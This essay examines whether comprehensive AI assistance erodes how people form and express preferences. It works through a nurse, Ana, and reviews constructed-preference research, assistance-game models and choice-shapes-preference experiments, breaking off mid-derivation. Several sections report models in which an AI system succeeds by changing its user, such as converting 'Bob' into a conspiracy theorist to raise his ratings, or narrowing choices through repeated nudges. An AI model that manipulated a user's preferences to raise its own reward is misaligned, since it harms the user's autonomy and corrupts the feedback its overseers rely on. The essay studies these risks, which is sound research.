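# Does comprehensive AI assistance erode how people form and express their own preferences?

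## What it means to form a preference and to express one

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for its user. Its assistance is comprehensive when it covers most of the user's tasks and decisions and often arrives before the user asks. People could gain a great deal from such assistance, but some researchers fear it could also make them worse at working out what they want and at showing it in what they say and do. No study has followed people through years of comprehensive assistance, so any answer must draw on partial evidence from economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science, which is easy to misread without a few distinctions.

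Take Ana, a nurse who is thinking of leaving her hospital. Her AI assistant plans the week's meals, orders the groceries, and drafts her replies to friends and colleagues. Every Sunday it cuts several hundred job advertisements to a list of five. Ana eats nearly all the meals, sends most of the messages with a word or two changed, and applies for the first job on the list. Last Sunday that was a post at a clinic. The assistant had also found a post as a school nurse but left it off the list.

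Preference formation is the process by which a person comes to have a preference through experience, choice and reflection. Preference expression is showing a preference to others, in words or actions. Either can fail without the other. Suppose Ana has applied for two jobs, one of them at a school. She may firmly prefer the school job, though nobody could tell from her applications. Or she may never have ranked the two, because nothing made her compare them. If the assistant answers a wedding invitation with "I'd love to come" and Ana presses send without thinking, she has expressed a preference that she may not have formed.

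A preference is how a person would rank options, such as one job over another. A value is a more lasting principle that a person uses to judge many different options, such as Ana's conviction that work should leave her evenings for her children. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call for a science of how AI systems change preferences, which they define more broadly to include unconscious likes and dislikes. They also warn that the two usual ways of finding out people's preferences, observing their choices and asking them directly, can both mislead. People choose with limited time and knowledge, and when asked, they may be less than truthful or be influenced by the wording of the question.

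### Found or made

Economists have mostly assumed that people's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments that suggest people construct their preferences when asked. He opens with a joke, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic shares, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

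The evidence came largely from gambles. Slovic and Lichtenstein ran a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino using two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The first gave eleven chances in twelve of winning 12 chips and one in twelve of losing 24. The second gave two chances in twelve of winning 79 chips and ten in twelve of losing 5. When asked to choose between them, people split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the second, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the first. Slovic's explanation is that a question about price makes people focus on the sums of money and give less weight to the odds. When he and two colleagues replaced cash prizes with things like a dinner for two, the rate at which people chose one bet but priced the other higher fell from 41% to 24%.

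*Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) sets out the same constructive view for judgment and choice in general. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) applies it to shoppers, who can process only limited information, often start without a well-defined preference, and form one using whatever strategy suits the task.

The economist Charles Plott tried, with David Grether, to discredit the gambling experiments, but they reproduced the results instead. He later proposed a way to reconcile those results with stable preferences, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people have coherent preferences but need to discover them. Various biases sway them in an unfamiliar task,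 but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience removes these inconsistencies. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his co-workers, testing Plott's hypothesis around 2000, found that departures from the standard theory often survived repeated, paid experience. Kahneman took a middle position in e-mails that Sugden reprints. He thought people can often tell which of their conflicting answers is more their own, typically the one they gave when calm and with time to think, but that on some questions they find no answer and are dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" of this kind to consult.

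Plott thinks Ana finds out what she wants by choosing, while Slovic thinks she forms the preference by choosing. If Plott is right, she will still have a ranking of clinic and school if she stops choosing, and a few trial shifts at each would reveal it. If Slovic is right, there may be no ranking for the assistant to get right or wrong, and the way it presents the options (a numbered list, say, with salaries in bold) will partly determine her answer. Psychologists have tested directly whether choosing changes what people want, and their experiments bear on which account is closer to the truth.

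### Why contentment proves little

Ana would say that she is happy with her assistant. That is some evidence that it serves her well, but weak evidence that she has lost nothing, because people can stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences, and illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping them from him would do him no harm.

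Writing about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen observed that people who are hungry, ill or subjugated may come to accept their circumstances and report that they are satisfied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives this as one of his reasons for asking what people are able to do and be, as well as how they feel about it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies this concern to AI, arguing that a system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped to induce or narrow. If school jobs never appear on Ana's list, she may come to feel that they were never right for her and become more satisfied with the list.

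Ana is not destitute, though, and observers can easily see adaptation where there is none. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, reviews evidence for and against widespread adaptation. One analysis of a British cohort born in 1970 found that past disadvantage strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds stayed in education, even among those who were able to stay. A survey of work in development studies found only limited support for widespread adaptation. Observers also mistake sensible trade-offs for damaged preferences, especially when judging people whose lives differ from their own. If what Ana cares about is the time with her children, a critic of AI assistants who sees her eating planned dinners could make the same mistake.

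Preferences that adapt to circumstance aren't always bad. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, compares the fox in the sour grapes fable with someone who knows that an option is closed and deliberately cultivates a taste for what remains. Both preferences fit the available options, but the fox is necessarily unaware of what explains his. Colburn argues that this hidden influence is harmful because it means the fox has not decided for himself. A lack of conscious effort isn't enough to threaten autonomy, since hunger also arises without conscious effort and doesn't threaten it.

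### Three routes to erosion

Help from an AI assistant could weaken Ana's preferences by giving her less practice at forming them. Franklin and colleagues describe how preferences shape behaviour and behaviour creates new preferences, often with the behaviour coming first. Someone who buys an odd-looking squash while wandering round a market may find that she likes squash. With the assistant's help, Ana makes fewer such chance discoveries and has fewer occasions to ask herself why she would take one job over another.

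A person could also take on the assistant's leanings. If she adopts its view on a matter that was hers to decide, she is deferring to it, and repeated deferral may turn into agreement. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's observation that a system that recommends films can become more accurate either by predicting the viewer better or by changing the viewer to fit its predictions. The second can happen without anyone intending it. People tend to grow fonder of what they see often, so a viewer who is lukewarm about thrillers may become a fan if the system keeps recommending them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that a change in values can be a person's own only if she could in principle notice it, since otherwise she cannot ask whether it suits her. They think AI tools can cause changes that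 fail this test.

The remaining route makes it harder for others to learn what Ana wants, without changing what she wants. Behaviour is informative when the person would have acted differently had they wanted something else. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether Ana likes fish. If she would cook fish from scratch on 30% of free evenings if she liked it and on 5% if she did not, seeing her cook it once moves the odds to six to one that she likes it. But if she would eat a ready-planned fish dinner 90% of the time if she liked fish and 80% of the time if she merely put up with it, seeing her eat one moves the odds from even to only nine to eight. An assistant that assumed she liked fish each time she finished it would plan more fish. This matters for assistance games, formal models in which a machine must infer a person's goal from their behaviour.

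### The case that help strengthens preferences

There is an equally serious argument that Ana's assistant makes her better at knowing what she wants. Villiger divides a rational choice into beliefs about what the options are, what each could lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much the person would value it. AI can improve all four. It can list restaurants within a ten-minute walk for a visitor looking for dinner in a strange city, point out that a shellfish place brings a risk of allergic reaction, put that risk at roughly 3%, and find descriptions of what such a reaction is like. Ana might hear of a dozen jobs from colleagues, and her assistant might add a kind of nursing she had never considered. Talking with it can also prompt her to notice what she wanted, as talking with a friend or a coach does.

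Even sticking to the list of five can be sensible. Searching takes time, and Villiger points out that it is rational to stop when the likely gain from looking further is worth less than the time it takes. Ana could use the hours she saves on groceries and routine messages to think about her working life, which she was not doing in the supermarket queue.

The constructed view of preferences also supports assistance here, though it seemed to count against it. If people build preferences from whatever is at hand, then without an assistant, Ana builds hers from tiredness, shop displays and her colleagues' habits. It is hard to see why these influences should be purer than an assistant's suggestions. And if Plott is right that people discover their preferences through experience and feedback, a program that explains the options and reminds Ana how her earlier choices turned out could speed up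 that discovery.

Villiger's argument generously assumes that people already choose rationally, that the AI is unbiased, and that users can roughly judge its accuracy. People who worry about erosion fear that these conditions won't hold. Even when they do, Villiger sees limits to what AI can do. In some choices, no option is better than the others, but the options aren't equal either, so a person has to commit to one. AI can help her commit, but it can't find a ranking because none exists. In other choices, such as those that will change what she cares about, nobody can know beforehand how much the outcome will be worth to her, and Villiger concludes that AI can't supply that knowledge.

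### Which influence is acceptable

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that AI systems will unavoidably influence what people want, and that this influence is not bad in itself. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and ask how far a system may change them. Their model tracks the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs at each point in time. The next state depends on all of these, on what the system does, and on how it presents things, which its designers largely control.

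Within that model they propose five constraints. A system should not set a person's layers of preference against one another. The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end. The system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what the person wants it should keep options open. The fifth constraint limits influence directly, by comparing the preferences expected under the system's policy $\pi$ with those expected under some baseline $\pi_0$:

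$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The gap may not exceed a set maximum at any step, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget.

Comparison with a baseline can detect a preference that Ana never forms because of the assistant. If she would have come to care about school nursing without the assistant but never does with it, the gap grows even though nothing in her has visibly changed. The test of looking back would miss this, because the fox endorses his life without grapes. The comparison's weak point is its baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open, along with the distance and the budget. They say that for education the right comparison might be a human tutor. Ana could be compared with herself with no help, with herself helped by a good careers adviser, or with herself using last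 year's software. These are three different baselines, and nobody can observe any of them once she has the assistant.

### Delegation and lost skills

Much of Ana's use of her assistant is ordinary delegation, and people have long delegated to accountants, secretaries and spouses. She hands over the task but keeps her own ranking of the possible results, so she would complain if the assistant filled the week's menu with liver. Erosion begins when she doesn't form such a ranking, when it changes without her noticing, or when she stops expressing it in anything she does.

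Losing a skill is a separate matter. Buijsman and colleagues study autonomy within particular domains, such as medicine or finance, and divide it into skilled competence and the capacity to form one's own values. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant may have lost nothing that matters. The same goes for mental arithmetic. They consider losing control over one's values much worse, partly because it is harder to repair. A person may regain a skill once the AI is gone, but someone whose values have shifted has to use those same values to look for the damage.

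The two kinds of loss are harder to separate than the programmer suggests. Franklin and colleagues note that people tend to prefer activities that come easily to them, so a cook who gets out of practice may come to want to cook less. People also rely on some skills to make judgments. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. An adviser in that position can still approve a recommendation, but has less knowledge to judge it by.

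### What to ask of any form of help

We can compare forms of help as different as software, cash grants and lottery prizes by asking three questions. The first is whether the help leaves the choice with the recipient. Ana still has a choice if an assistant suggests five jobs with reasons and keeps the other hundreds a click away, but not if it sends off the applications itself.

Psychologists say people have control when outcomes depend on what they do, and people can have it without being given a choice. If an assistant never asked Ana anything but changed the menu according to what she left on her plate, she would have some control over dinner without ever having a decision to make. People can also be given a choice that doesn't affect the outcome, as when every job on a list leads to the same agency and the same contract.

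It also matters whether the recipient can refuse. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Sen, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could have eaten. A right to refuse can also be merely formal. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients who ask for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors remain free to prescribe more than it advises, but those who do are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences and even being prosecuted.

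## What theory predicts when an assistant acts for a person

Computer scientists have built mathematical models of assistants like Ana's for more than a decade. A modeller writes down what the person wants, what the machine can observe and what each of them can do, and works out how the two would behave if both made good choices or if one made a particular mistake. No real people are tested. The results hold wherever the model's assumptions hold, so the question for each model is whether Ana and her assistant fit those assumptions.

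### The assistance game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, though the robot may be a piece of software. At each step both players see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)$$

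Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ is what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates those probabilities as it watches her act. Together they try to maximize total reward over time.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both do better when the robot knows what satisfies her. This gives her a reason to teach it, even though the rules of the game don't require teaching.

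A person can teach an assistant her preferences by choosing something slightly worse for herself. In one of the paper's examples, a human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot interprets two staples as a general preference for staples, it will make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Ana does the same when she turns down a good dinner so that the assistant won't plan it every Tuesday.

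Both players lose when the robot misjudges what the human wants, so if they play well, both will make some effort to prevent it. Her behaviour therefore stays informative enough to justify that effort, until knowing more would not change what the robot does. Her expression of preferences can erode only through some departure from the game, such as when she doesn't bother to teach the robot, the robot misreads her, or the reward isn't really hers. The model cannot show whether assistance erodes how she forms preferences, because it assumes that she knew what she wanted before play began.

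### Misreading and learning to be understood

A machine that misreads people can leave them with no way to show what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A human adds one more block, then a robot adds another. The human wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block at the side and one on top.

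A literal-minded robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone building the wide shape must place a block at the side, while someone building the tall shape could start with either block. If the robot begins with probability $b$ that she wants the wide shape, a block at the side raises this only to $2b/(1+b)$. For example, 20% rises to one third. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. Starting on top would have misled it even more. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does on her turn.

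The robot can solve this by considering what she would do if she knew it was watching. If she wanted the tall shape, she would start on top, since that move fits no other goal and takes no extra effort. A block at the side must then mean she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has such a signal. They prove that in these games, one round of this reasoning removes the robot's uncertainty in a single step and leads to the best possible play. The proof assumes the human is almost perfectly rational, which Ana is unlikely to be at seven in the evening. A robot that treats every move as a deliberate signal will also infer goals from moves she makes without thinking.

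A real person and assistant also have to learn how to play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human acts on her current preference, which only she knows. The assistant sees her action, responds, and then sees how much reward they earned together. It has to learn what her actions mean while she learns how it responds to them. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies.

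They give efficient learning methods whose total reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computing theory is false. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular pair may do much better. Over $T$ rounds, the average shortfall per round from the 63% mark shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, or faster, as $T^{-1/2}$, if the players agree on a code of signals in advance.

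This result applies to Ana only if her preferences don't change in response to anything the assistant does, though they may change from round to round for other reasons. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to help faces fundamental limits if later preferences can depend on earlier play. That is the case people worry about when they say an assistant might shape its user.

### How much a choice reveals

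Suppose Ana can have fish or pasta for dinner, and the assistant starts by treating each as equally likely to be the one she prefers. When she chooses freely, she picks the dinner she prefers on 80% of evenings. On the others, she is tired or wants a change.

Information theory measures what an observer learns in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an even question completely. After one free choice the assistant can be 80% sure which dinner she prefers, and it has gained

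$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the assistant preselects one of the dinners at random. Ana accepts it without thought on 90% of evenings and otherwise chooses as before. If she prefers the preselected dish, she gets it by default on 90% of evenings and by choice on 80% of the rest, for a total of 98%.

| | She prefers the preselected dish | She prefers the other dish |
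|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 98% | 92% |
| She refuses | 2% | 8% |

An acceptance therefore moves the assistant's estimate only from 50% to $98/(98+92)$, or 51.6%. A refusal moves it to 80% in favour of the other dish, as far as a free choice would, but she refuses on only one evening in twenty. On average, an evening yields 0.015 bits of information, about a nineteenth of what a free choice yields. About 95% of that information comes from refusals.

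An assistant could also become overconfident, which is worse than learning slowly. If it treated her acceptances as free choices, then after she had accepted fish three times in a row it would estimate a 98.5% probability that she preferred fish, when the correct figure is 54.7%.

The assistant can also ask Ana what she wants. If her answers are as reliable as her free choices, asking her on one evening in ten, with nothing preselected, nearly triples what the assistant learns over those ten evenings. So comprehensive help need not prevent the assistant from learning her preferences, provided that she still makes a real choice on some evenings and the assistant knows which ones.

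The 90% figure in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If Ana accepted without thought only half the time, an average evening would yield 0.091 bits, which is a third of what a free choice yields instead of a nineteenth. We would need to measure how much signal real users lose.

### Easy choices reveal little

It also matters which choices a person keeps. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse inverse decision theory, the problem of working out someone's preferences from their yes-or-no decisions. They prove that uncertainty makes those preferences easier to infer. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how the decider weighs public health against freedom of movement. But people disagree about whether to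 quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, so an observer can learn from each person's decision what that person cares about.

Ana faces such a decision at work when she must choose whether to wake the doctor on call at night for a patient who may be getting worse. Let $c$ be how bad she considers a needless call, and $1-c$ how bad she considers a missed emergency. If she weighs these sensibly, she calls whenever the probability of an emergency is at least $c$. An observer who sees her call at 26% but not at 24% can place $c$ near 25%, so she considers a missed emergency about three times as bad as a needless call.

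To find $c$ within a margin $\epsilon$, the observer needs a number of decisions that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near her threshold are. If such cases become ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. If they disappear, no number is enough. Laidlaw and Russell show that uncertain decisions can reveal the trade-off even when the decider is not choosing optimally, for instance because she ignores some of the evidence, as long as her mistakes fit certain patterns.

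It is natural to hand an assistant the agonising decisions and keep the obvious ones. Someone who did this could make dozens of choices a day while revealing almost nothing about her trade-offs. By this reasoning, if Ana wants the assistant to understand her, she would do better to let it handle the easy cases and make the close calls herself, though that is more tiring.

### Twenty dinners

So far Ana has known what she likes. Suppose instead that she can choose between a familiar meal, worth 0.6 to her, and one she has never tried. The new meal is equally likely to be worth 1 (she loves it) or 0 (she can't finish it), and she will know which after tasting it once. She has 20 dinners ahead.

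The new meal is worth 0.5 on average, less than the familiar one. An assistant that always serves the best current guess therefore serves the familiar meal every night, for a total of $20 \times 0.6 = 12$. If it serves the new meal once, the first dinner is worth 0.5 on average. After that Ana gets the better of the two meals, which is worth 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half:

$$0.5 + 19 \times \frac{1 + 0.6}{2} = 15.7$$

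On average, the trial loses 0.1 on the first night and gains 3.7 over the whole period. It would be worthwhile even with only two dinners left. Half the time it goes badly, and she ends with 11.4, slightly less than if nobody had experimented.

The assistant that never experiments makes no mistake on any single evening, so Ana would have nothing to complain about, but she misses the chance to form a new preference. The calculation gives the same result whether tasting reveals a liking she already had or creates one.

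But it would be unfair to blame assistance itself. Without an assistant, Ana might also cook the familiar meal for 20 nights, because trying a new recipe takes effort and people are often cautious about dinner. An assistant that planned ahead would get her to try one.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) turns this situation into a general model. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide her time between trying them out and playing the one that looks best. In the assistive version, she asks for a machine but a robot decides which one to play, and she sees the payout while the robot sees only what she asks for. Similarly, when Ana requests a dinner, the assistant may serve something else, and it never finds out directly whether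 she enjoyed the meal.

A robot can easily help a person who knows her own tastes and asks for her favourite more often than for anything else. If it always provides her most frequent request, it will make only a limited number of mistakes. The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues consider someone who chooses between an option of known value and an uncertain one, and always requests whichever has been best so far. After a few bad experiences with the uncertain option, she stops requesting it and the robot stops providing it, so neither gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that, with a probability above zero, the pair settles on the worse option for good.

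A robot that takes her learning into account can avoid the trap. It tries every option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise plays the one she requests most. If she most often requests the option with the best average reward so far, the share of poor choices falls towards zero. In this model, an assistant can improve how a person forms preferences by making her try options she would have skipped.

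The team also ran simulations with four options, 50 rounds and several learning strategies for the simulated humans. One simulated human requested the best option so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot trained on that strategy raised her total by 2.13 points, while one designed on the assumption that she already knew what she wanted lowered it by 3.95. Under four of the five learning strategies, the robot with this mistaken assumption did worse than no help.

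A strategy that works poorly alone can work well with a robot's help. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats a request after a good outcome and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, she abandons even the best option after a single disappointment. But the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last round went. With its help, her average loss compared with always playing the best option was 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Ana may therefore be easier to help if she complains about every bad dinner than if she chooses wisely but gives no feedback.

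In one version of the game, the robot must either act or let the human act. The trained robot tended to first try the options on her behalf, then watch what she chose, and then act on its best estimate of her tastes until the end. That last stage resembles comprehensive assistance. It does no harm in the model, because her tastes are fixed and the game stops after 50 rounds. A real assistant might stay in that stage for years, and it could miss changes in her tastes because it would no longer be watching what she chose.

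*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines how much an observer can find out about someone's preferences by watching her learn. The first kind of learner it considers is assumed only to choose well in the long run, meaning that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify her favourite option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but cannot be guaranteed to recover the rest of her ranking. In the proof, a person picks the same option every time. She may love it and dislike everything else, or she may be indifferent among all the options, and her behaviour would be the same in both cases.

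The other kind of learner chooses better options more often but never settles on one. In the limit, she picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is its value to her and $\beta$ measures how consistently she chooses. With $\beta = 1$, someone who ends up eating fish on 73% of evenings and pasta on 27% values fish about one unit more than pasta. An observer who knows $\beta$ can recover all her values from how often she picks each option, though the estimates are poor for options she rarely picks.

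An assistant that helps Ana settle quickly on her favourites thus loses evidence about what else she might want. This does no harm while her favourites are available. But when the fishmonger closes, or the clinic withdraws the job, the assistant needs that evidence to work out her second choice.

### A small push in one direction

Three further models describe how help could do harm. In the first, the assistant is truthful, knows what the person values, and has no aims of its own. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even such a system can erode a person's agency, meaning roughly her power to set and pursue her own goals.

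In one simulation, a person chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average payoff. The value she places on each option drifts at random, and without AI she chooses all four about equally often. An AI system is then added that suggests the option it predicts she values most, and each suggestion slightly raises that option's value to her. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences. By the end, she chooses one option almost every time, and her total reward is higher than it was without the AI.

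Even so small a push can matter if it always goes the same way. As a rough calculation, 10,000 random pushes of one unit mostly cancel out, typically leaving a value about 100 units from where it began. The same number of pushes of only 1/200 of a unit, all in one direction, would move it 50 units. The drift also speeds up, because a higher value attracts more suggestions. Chance can determine which option starts as the favourite. In a separate simulation, an AI that only estimated the values of four equally good options from recent results ranked one of them top 31% of the time and another only 18%.

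The simulation leaves out most of what would keep Ana's choices varied in real life. She would tire of fish within two weeks, and her children would notice the repetition sooner. More importantly, Mitelut and colleagues treat agency in these simulations as keeping options open, so a narrower range of choices counts as a loss by definition. The other three options remain available throughout, and by her own standards Ana is doing better. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether she could still return to choosing them, which the simulation doesn't test. Capping how far the AI could shift any value kept her choices more varied, a simple example of designing assistants to preserve people's options.

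### Changing the person who gives the marks

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a formal model of the risk that Sharadin saw in film recommenders, that a system can succeed by changing its user. It resembles the standard model of a machine that acts to maximise reward, except that the person's outlook, $\theta_t$, can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does. Suppose that designers train the system to maximise her satisfaction as she feels it at each moment:

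$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is how many steps ahead the system plans. This looks respectful, but in the paper's main example it leads somewhere unpleasant. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates each further one at +100. For any plan longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

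A more general theorem applies to a person who can have one of two outlooks. If the AI can permanently switch her from the first to the second, and she can be more satisfied on average in the second, then a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by switching her. These conditions are narrow, since real people have more than two outlooks and can change back. The theorem also describes the best policy, which a real training process may not find.

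Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because a short-sighted system will serve clickbait that pleases readers now but loses their trust later, where a far-sighted one would not. Holding on to the person's original preferences is also unsafe. A therapy chatbot that did so might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for the system, including the person's final judgement and the preferences she would have had without the AI. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many cases the system should do nothing. Under the most cautious target, the system acts only if doing so leaves the person better off by the standards of every outlook she might come to have.

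Like Kanwal and Tran's test, their definition of influence compares the person's outlook with a baseline, here how it would have developed had the AI done nothing. Under this definition, a good language teacher influences people, and so does a manipulator. The authors accept this, and point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits a story in which the influence seems welcome. If Ana's assistant coaxes her into liking vegetables, the equations may be the same as if it had coaxed her into liking whatever was easiest to order. Judging between the two cases requires a standard from outside the model.

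### Saving the effort of explaining

In the last of these models, nobody's preferences change. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who know what they want and how to do the task themselves, but use AI to save time. The AI's default suits the average user. Each user decides how much to tell the AI about her own tastes, weighing the effort of explaining them against how poorly the result would otherwise match them. She can also do the task without AI, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

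A toy version with invented numbers shows the pattern. A person's distance from the default is how much accepting it would annoy her, measured on the same scale as effort. Explaining what she wants takes 3 units of effort and halves the mismatch, while doing the job alone takes 8 and leaves no mismatch. She picks the option with the lowest total of effort and mismatch. Someone at distance 2 accepts the default, and so does someone at distance 5, because explaining would bring her total to 5.5. Someone at distance 9 explains and is left with a mismatch of 4.5. Someone at distance 12 works alone and has no mismatch. The person at distance 5 therefore ends up furthest from her own taste. Castro and colleagues prove the corresponding result in their full model, where people whose tastes fall between the most common and the rarest lose the most of their own voice.

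When everyone uses the AI, what people produce varies less than what they want. If developers then train the next AI on that output, the default becomes even more typical and unusual tastes become harder to convey, so fewer people try to convey them. In some versions of the model, this continues until all the output is identical. People who can still work without the AI prevent that, because their work puts variety back into the training data. Making it easier for people to explain their tastes, such as through stored instructions or spoken requests, also helps.

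This model comes closest to describing Ana's replies to her friends. She knows how she would have put things, and "Sounds lovely, count me in!" is close enough. Each time, the trade is sensible, and she is no worse off by her own standards, since she could always write the message herself. But her friends learn a little less about her, and so does any system that later treats the message as evidence of how she talks.

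The model assumes that users know their own tastes, so it may understate the effect. If rational people with settled preferences accept the default instead of stating what they want, people with half-formed preferences may do so more readily. But the model also omits a benefit to people who don't yet know what they want to say, who may find out by reading a draft and disliking it.

### What would have to be true

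A model with one simulated person is enough to show that a truthful assistant with no aims of its own can still narrow someone's choices. But simulating more people can't show whether Ana's assistant has narrowed her choices, or by how much.

The predictions can also reverse depending on how people are assumed to learn what they like, and nobody has checked that assumption. Chan and colleagues trained robots to help one kind of simulated human, then paired them with other kinds. The robot trained on people who mostly request the best option so far helped five of the six kinds, while the robot trained on people who explore in a near-optimal way made five of the six worse off. To know which robot they are building, designers need to know how actual people learn what they like, but the study used only simulated people.

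In these examples, Ana may come to like a dish by tasting it, and Bob's outlook changes because of what the system shows him, but no one comes to like something because they chose it. In the model, an assistant that served Ana the right 20 dinners would do her as much good as picking them herself. If people partly construct their preferences by choosing, as Slovic's experiments suggest, then the models leave out a drawback of having someone else choose, and measuring it would take experiments on real people.

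## Psychology experiments on whether choosing shapes what people want

Psychologists have studied whether choosing something makes people want it more since 1956. Most use the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced. People rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate the whole set again. Studies have repeatedly found that the chosen item rises in the second rating and the rejected item falls. Researchers call this change the spread.

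There are two main explanations. According to cognitive dissonance theory, turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by observing their own behavior, as they would learn what a stranger likes. On either account, choosing helps form preferences. If Ana narrowly chose the clinic over the school, she would then want the clinic more firmly, a step she would miss if her assistant chose for her.

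### A flaw in the method

For about fifty years, researchers treated the spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Then *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the method can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change.

The problem is that rankings are noisy. Suppose someone ranks fifteen prints and puts a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth. If she ranked them again ten minutes later, she would move a few even though her tastes hadn't changed. If she picks the Chagall over the Monet after her first ranking, she may well have liked it better all along and ranked the two slightly wrong. Her second ranking will tend to correct the error, and the researcher will record the correction as a change of preference.

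A little algebra shows why this happens on average. Let $D$ be the gap between the two prints in the first ranking. Suppose that no preferences change and that the gap in the second ranking still averages $D$ across everyone. A share $p$ of people choose the print they first ranked higher, and their second gap averages $G_{\text{high}}$. The rest choose the other print, and their second gap averages $G_{\text{low}}$. Then

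$$p\,G_{\text{high}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{low}} = D$$

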